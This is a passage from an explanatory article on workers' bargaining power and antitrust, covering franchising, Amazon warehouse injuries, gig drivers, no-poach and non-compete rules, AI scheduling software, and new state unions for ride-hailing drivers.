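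Discussing brand control with Nick Hanauer, Callaci said franchise owners were not asking for the legal right to put worse beef in a Big Mac. If chains could set only quality standards, he expected more of them to own their restaurants, as Chipotle and Starbucks do. He noted that those two tend to pay better than McDonald's or Taco Bell. Seid also expects that making chains joint employers would push them toward owning their outlets, but he regards this as a loss because fewer people, including immigrants and first-time entrepreneurs, would get the chance to own a business.

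### Pace and injuries at Amazon

Amazon's warehouses show that a company can put heavy pressure on workers without franchising, since Amazon employs most of its warehouse staff itself. According to *Amazon's Outsized Role* (2024), a report by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights advocacy group, Amazon accounted for 37 percent of American warehouse employment. The injury rate across the warehouse industry was twice the average for private employers.

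Amazon had 79 percent of the workers in warehouses with at least 1,000 employees but 86 percent of the injuries, The Nation reported, citing the project's analysis of government data. This implies an injury rate about 1.6 times that of the other large warehouses combined. Amazon's rate was almost triple Walmart's.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pace or monitoring, because companies may handle different goods or record injuries differently. The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labor policy, blamed Amazon's pace requirements, but also its warehouse and workstation design and the pressure it put on injured workers to return. Gutelius and Pinto (2023) studied the question more directly in *Pain Points* by surveying Amazon warehouse workers about pace, monitoring and health together. Their survey found much higher injury rates than the official figures. Company records may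 therefore miss many injuries, although a survey may also count minor ones that employers don't have to report.

In warehouses without robots, workers often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete floors, and robots have largely ended this, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*. Yet the same article describes alarming injury rates at sites with robots. One possible reason is that workers who no longer walk to the shelves can handle more items an hour, and the company raises the target to match. If so, the target causes the harm, and Amazon could lower it without giving up the robots.

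### From franchise owners to Uber drivers

Callaci also sees franchising as a legal model for gig work. He told Pitchfork Economics that franchise companies had won the freedom to control people they did not employ, and that Amazon's outsourced delivery program, Uber and Lyft all built on that freedom. Bloomberg, introducing his interview on its Odd Lots podcast, compared the treatment of Uber drivers to that of a local Chick-fil-A operator.

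*Puppet Entrepreneurship* suggests testing the comparison by asking whether the supposedly independent person makes business decisions or carries out instructions. For Uber drivers, the answer is mixed. They can choose their own hours, which most fast-food owners can't, but they generally don't set the fare. They also have no staff to pass the pressure on to. Uber monitors drivers directly through the app, so it doesn't need a local owner to supervise them.

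Amazon's delivery program is closer to a franchise than Uber is, because local contractors employ Amazon's drivers. For restaurants, the remedy Callaci puts first is joint employment, in which the company shares an employer's duties with the local business. That would suit Amazon's drivers better than Uber's, who have no local employer.

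## How would collective bargaining and competition law give workers more power?

Joint employment is one part of a wider program that Callaci and Vaheesan set out in the journal New Labor Forum. They want workers to bargain collectively with the companies that control their work, and they want antitrust law to restrain those companies where bargaining can't.

### Why bargaining comes first

Callaci and Vaheesan agree that more competition among employers would reduce employer power, but they consider collective bargaining more effective. They argue that the government often can't split a large employer into smaller ones, while workers can bargain with an employer of any size. Their broad idea of employer power suggests another reason. If several restaurants compete for the sandwich maker, her pay may move closer to the $30 an hour she adds, but every restaurant may still time her orders,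 whereas a union can bargain over the timing.

Collective bargaining and competition law can conflict. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, opposed a hospital merger in Rhode Island. Two commissioners said they opposed it partly to protect workers from monopsony. But most of the affected workers had unions, and those unions supported the merger. Callaci and Vaheesan side with the unions, because the likely alternative buyers were anti-union companies and private equity firms. Research by the economists Elena Prager and Matthew Schmitt partly supports their position. After hospital mergers that greatly increased concentration, wage growth slowed for workers with specialized hospital skills, but it slowed less where unions were strong.

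But workers first have to win a union, and a powerful employer can make that very hard. In *It's Time for Labor to Embrace Anti-Monopoly*, Callaci describes the 2021 union vote at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. Amazon could hire consultants at $10,000 a day and even get nearby traffic lights retimed, which kept organizers from talking to workers at the end of a shift. He concludes that unions and the movement against monopoly need each other.

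### How control came apart from employment

American labor law covers what an employer does inside its own company. Subway and the owner of a Subway shop are separate businesses, so Subway's control over the owner falls under antitrust law, which covers how companies treat each other. This is the main reason Callaci and Vaheesan think unions can't ignore antitrust.

They trace the problem to the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which outlawed secondary boycotts and excluded independent contractors from the law that protects union organizing. A company could then avoid a union by having another business employ its workers or by calling them contractors.

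But for the next thirty years, antitrust law limited how far a company could control a business it did not own. A company that wanted to dictate prices or territories generally had to buy the outlet, which made it the employer. Some companies already had this kind of control without becoming employers. In 1963 the Teamsters union complained to Congress that oil companies enjoyed "double-barreled immunity", because they controlled gas station dealers like employees while classifying them as contractors.

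The Supreme Court's 1977 *Sylvania* decision made this much easier. A television maker had restricted where its retailers could sell, and the court reasoned that such restraints could make a business more efficient. Later rulings extended this approach to price controls. Judges now usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits. In their paper on vertical restraints, Callaci and colleagues cite research showing that defendants win at least 97 percent of these cases.

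*Sylvania* removed much of the legal risk from franchising, but it can't explain the model's whole rise, since McDonald's already had thousands of restaurants by 1977.

### What the proposals would change for a worker

Callaci and Vaheesan want the FTC to limit vertical restraints again, using its authority over "unfair methods of competition." The owner of the sandwich shop could then raise prices or find a cheaper supplier instead of cutting staff hours. Whether the sandwich maker would gain depends on what the owner did with the extra money.

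The evidence here is weak. Callaci and colleagues compared the pay that franchise chains advertised for the same occupation, in the same area and quarter. Chains that controlled prices, opening hours or inventory tended to advertise lower pay, as did chains with access to the franchise owner's data. But most of these differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only chains in the same industry. Restaurant chains use many of these controls and also pay badly, and there were too few chains in each industry to separate the effect of the controls from that of the industry. Callaci and colleagues say these are not estimates of cause and effect.

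Merger review could keep mergers from reducing workers' choice of employers. If the only two hospitals in a town want to merge, antitrust agencies would consider the effect on nurses' pay as well as on patients' bills. The government's 2023 merger guidelines were the first to mention labor markets explicitly, according to Prager (2025) in *Antitrust Enforcement in Labor Markets*. A year earlier, the Justice Department had blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, the first merger case it won mainly on the grounds of harm to workers, though those workers were writers of likely bestsellers and not typical of workers generally. In *Workers Are an Untapped Resource for Antitrust Enforcers*, Callaci and Vaheesan suggest that the agencies also ask workers and their unions what a merger would do.

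A union can sometimes win more for workers from a merger than the antitrust agencies can. When Microsoft set out to buy the game company Activision, it agreed with the Communications Workers of America not to interfere if Activision's workers tried to unionize. Callaci and Vaheesan see such neutrality agreements as a model for mergers that would mainly harm workers. The FTC sued to stop the Activision deal anyway, because of its possible effects on rivals and customers, but Microsoft completed it in 2023. That December, the union and Microsoft agreed on terms for AI at ZeniMax, another Microsoft game business. The company has to tell the union when AI may affect its members' work, and bargain over the effects if the union asks.

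However, a neutrality agreement doesn't help workers at other companies. A merger leaves them with one fewer potential employer, and they get no union in exchange.

The Robinson-Patman Act, which forbids large buyers from demanding special discounts that don't reflect a supplier's lower costs, would help workers less directly. Callaci and Vaheesan give the example of Carolina Mills, a yarn maker that blamed its decline on Walmart. Walmart pressed clothing makers for lower prices, and the clothing makers then pressed Carolina Mills. A study that Callaci and Vaheesan cite attributes about 10 percent of American wage stagnation between 1978 and 2014 to the growing power of large buyers. Stricter enforcement might leave the yarn maker with enough money for a raise, but its workers would still need some way to get it.

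### When chains dropped their no-poach clauses

The best evidence for any part of this program comes from a study of no-poach clauses. Krueger and Ashenfelter found these clauses in 58 percent of the large franchise chains' contracts they examined, and Washington State's attorney general then began investigating them. Between July 2018 and February 2020, 239 chains signed legally binding promises to stop using the clauses nationwide.

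Because the chains signed at different times, Callaci, Gibson and colleagues (2024) could measure the promise's effect on pay in *The Effect of Franchise No-poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings*. They used job advertisements and salaries that workers reported to the website Glassdoor. For each job at a chain that had signed, they estimated what it would have paid without the promise by combining the chain's earlier pay for that occupation with pay trends at employers that had not signed. The difference between actual and estimated pay was the effect of the promise.

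Advertised pay rose by about 6 percent. Pay reported on Glassdoor rose more slowly, by about 4 percent at the end of the period and 2.3 percent on average. This is plausible because advertisements show what a new hire would get, while many Glassdoor users report pay set some time earlier. Before the chains signed, their pay had moved much like other employers' pay.

These results count against Seid's argument that fast-food workers can always walk across the parking lot to another job. If nearby competitors had been enough to protect workers, pay shouldn't have risen when the clauses were dropped. In 2022 a federal judge used reasoning similar to Seid's to dismiss a worker's case against McDonald's, noting that there were at least 42 other quick-service restaurants within three miles of her home. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year.

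The gains were modest, though, and smaller for hourly workers like the sandwich maker. Advertised pay rose 5.3 percent for salaried jobs, often managers' jobs, and 4.5 percent for hourly ones. Hourly pay also took longer to rise, which the researchers suggest was because nobody told workers about the change. If a no-poach clause had held the sandwich maker's pay at $20, removing it would raise her pay to $20.90, still $9.10 less than the $30 she adds.

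The estimate is somewhat uncertain because advertised pay isn't always what a new worker gets, and Glassdoor users choose whether to report their pay. Rival employers may also have raised pay to keep up with the chains, which would make the measured effect too small, so the researchers prefer comparisons with employers in other industries.

The paper contrasts its results with research on minimum wages, which tend to help the lowest-paid workers most. This fits the order of priorities in the New Labor Forum article. Competition among employers raises pay, but workers with little room to negotiate may gain more from a wage floor or a union contract.

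### Unions that governed whole industries

If a union wins higher wages at one small employer, such as a sandwich shop, the shop next door can undercut that employer. Callaci (2023), in *Labor Unions and the Problem of Monopoly*, looks at unions that solved this problem by setting terms for every competitor at once.

Many trade unionists have preferred industries with a few big companies, which can afford higher wages and don't need to compete for every sale. Callaci looks instead at coal mining, clothing and trucking, which had many small employers and workers who were fairly easy to replace. Unions there negotiated "master agreements" that set a minimum wage for all the unionized companies in a market. In *How Antitrust Law Can Help Rebuild Labor* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2023), he argues that employers came to value these agreements almost as much as workers did, because the agreements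 protected them from ruinous price-cutting. Antitrust law largely stopped the companies from making such agreements among themselves.

Non-union companies could undercut union agreements by staying out and paying less. From 1933 to 1935, a New Deal program let the federal government extend a union's terms to them. After that program collapsed, trucking kept a version of the system because the government still regulated freight prices. By 1958, truckers at small companies earned about as much as the best-paid factory workers.

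Callaci says manufacturers paid for this arrangement, but their customers probably paid some of it too. The arrangement also depended on rules that kept new trucking companies out, so critics could fairly call it a cartel in which the union took a share of the gains. The Teamsters lost much of their power after Congress relaxed those rules in 1980.

Callaci's modern version would use public wage boards, which set pay and conditions for a whole industry. He points to a California proposal for fast food. The state created a fast-food council in 2023, and the industry's minimum wage rose to $20 an hour the following April. He would also repeal the ban on secondary boycotts, so that a strong union could strike in support of workers at a weaker company.

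An industry-wide agreement could in principle also cover the pace of work. If no restaurant could discipline staff based on order times, an owner who gave up the practice wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

### Is antitrust the right tool?

Manne and Albrecht (2025), in *Labor Antitrust*, argue that enforcers have gone further than the research supports. They point out that most of the direct evidence that mergers lower wages comes from only two papers, and that the findings are mixed. The FTC seems to have been cautious too. In 2023 it proposed asking merging companies for detailed information about their workers, but left those questions out of the final rule.

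This is a good reason to be careful about predicting the effect of a particular merger. It is a weaker objection to banning no-poach clauses, because researchers have measured what happened to pay in hundreds of chains.

Prager's review identifies a bigger limit on the whole program. Antitrust law allows a company to have power over its workers, and enforcers can act only when companies collude, merge or abuse that power in particular ways. They can do nothing about the ordinary difficulty of looking for another job. Callaci and Vaheesan say that nearly all workers face employer power, however many employers are nearby, which implies that most of the problem lies outside antitrust law.

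Enforcement is also rare. Prager reports that federal actions with a labor component rose from one in 2010–2014 to seven in 2020–2024. The government lost several of its no-poach and wage-fixing cases but won its first criminal conviction for wage-fixing.

The legal scholar Hiba Hafiz (2025) objects from the other direction, arguing that enforcers still treat the competitive market wage as correct and look for harm only when pay falls below it. In her view, Congress rejected that standard in the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which favored wages that workers had bargained for together. The standard matters to workers whose employer speeds up the work, because an enforcer who compares restaurants will find nothing unusual if every one in town has adopted the same pace.

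Callaci and Vaheesan share much of this criticism. They want antitrust to protect fair competition, by which they mean, in part, competition that doesn't exploit workers. But a movement that wants to disperse economic power is in some tension with one that wants strong unions. In Boston Review, the labor law scholar Brishen Rogers argues that antitrust law still restricts workers' organizing in many cases, and that labor law reform is just as necessary.

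### Non-competes after the federal ban

A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining a rival for some time after leaving a job. In April 2024 the FTC issued a rule banning nearly all of them, but a federal court in Texas blocked it before it took effect. The Open Markets Institute led 16 other organizations in urging the FTC to defend the ban. The FTC instead voted 3–1 to drop its appeals in September 2025. It formally withdrew the rule in February 2026, as Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026) reports.

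The FTC now pursues individual companies over non-competes. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Steps Up Targeted Enforcement Against Employee Noncompetes* describes its largest case so far, against the pest-control company Rollins. Rollins had barred most of its workers from the industry for two years within 75 miles of where they had worked. The Rollins order covers more than 18,000 people, and an order against a pet cremation company covers almost 1,800. When the FTC proposed banning non-competes, it estimated that they bound 30 million Americans.

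One of the smaller cases, which is closer to Callaci's research, involved Adamas, a contractor that supplies cleaners and front-desk staff to buildings. The FTC ordered it to stop enforcing agreements that penalized some other employers for hiring its workers. Several states have also limited non-competes for healthcare workers, according to Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails*.

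The Open Markets Institute has also asked a federal appeals court to let workers challenge a no-hire agreement that the grocery chains Kroger and Albertsons allegedly made during a 2022 strike.

### What would reach an AI system?

Callaci and Vaheesan don't apply their program to AI, but it might apply if, for example, a chain required every restaurant to install AI software that writes schedules and scores each worker's speed.

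A union could ask the owner not to discipline anyone based on a score alone. It couldn't make the chain change the software unless the chain was a joint employer or Congress repealed the ban on secondary boycotts. Limits on vertical restraints could let the owner refuse the software, but an owner who found it useful would keep it. A narrower rule might work better. It would let the chain still collect total sales, which it needs to calculate its fees, while the owner kept individual workers' records private.

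Bans on non-competes and no-poach clauses would make it easier for the sandwich maker to leave, but that helps only if other restaurants treat her differently. The Robinson-Patman Act wouldn't affect the software, and neither would merger review unless the chain was buying a competitor. Antitrust law would matter more if rival employers used the same program to share wage data and hold down pay. The Justice Department has already settled with poultry companies accused of sharing wage information for that purpose.

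Laws aimed at the technology itself are more direct, but they have had limited success. Since 2022 California has required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and has forbidden quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the bathroom. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. US senators introduced two bills on workplace surveillance and automated management in 2023, but neither became law in that Congress. The recent posts on the Open Markets Institute's labor page include no campaign for such a bill.

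### Drivers who can bargain over an algorithm

The current laws closest to Callaci's program cover Uber and Lyft drivers. In May 2026, Massachusetts became the first state to recognize a union of ride-hailing drivers (PBS News, *Uber, Lyft drivers in Massachusetts certify first statewide ride-hailing union*, 2026). California's labor board has since recognized one too (Leathley, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law but is at an earlier stage.

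Under these laws, drivers remain independent contractors, but one union can negotiate for all of them across a state. That resembles the old master agreements, except that every covered company has to bargain. According to Jackson Lewis' *Collective Bargaining Rights for Rideshare Drivers*, the subjects of bargaining in California and Illinois include pay and "deactivation", in which a company cuts a driver off from the app. Drivers can therefore bargain over decisions that an algorithm may make.

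To represent drivers, a union needs to show support from only 30 percent of active drivers in California, or 25 percent in Massachusetts, if nobody challenges it. This low threshold makes it possible to organize a scattered workforce, but the union may end up representing many people who never chose it.

The laws may also face an antitrust challenge. The labor exemption protects workers' collective action from antitrust law, but it is uncertain whether it covers independent contractors. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to exempt Seattle's ordinance on drivers' bargaining, partly because the state did not supervise the process. To avoid this problem, California's law requires a state board to approve any agreement. In an article for the employers' law firm Littler, MacDonald and Ring note that courts have not yet tested the new state laws.

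Drivers are also gaining these rights as self-driving cars spread. The more rides Uber and Lyft can provide without drivers, the less a strike will cost them.
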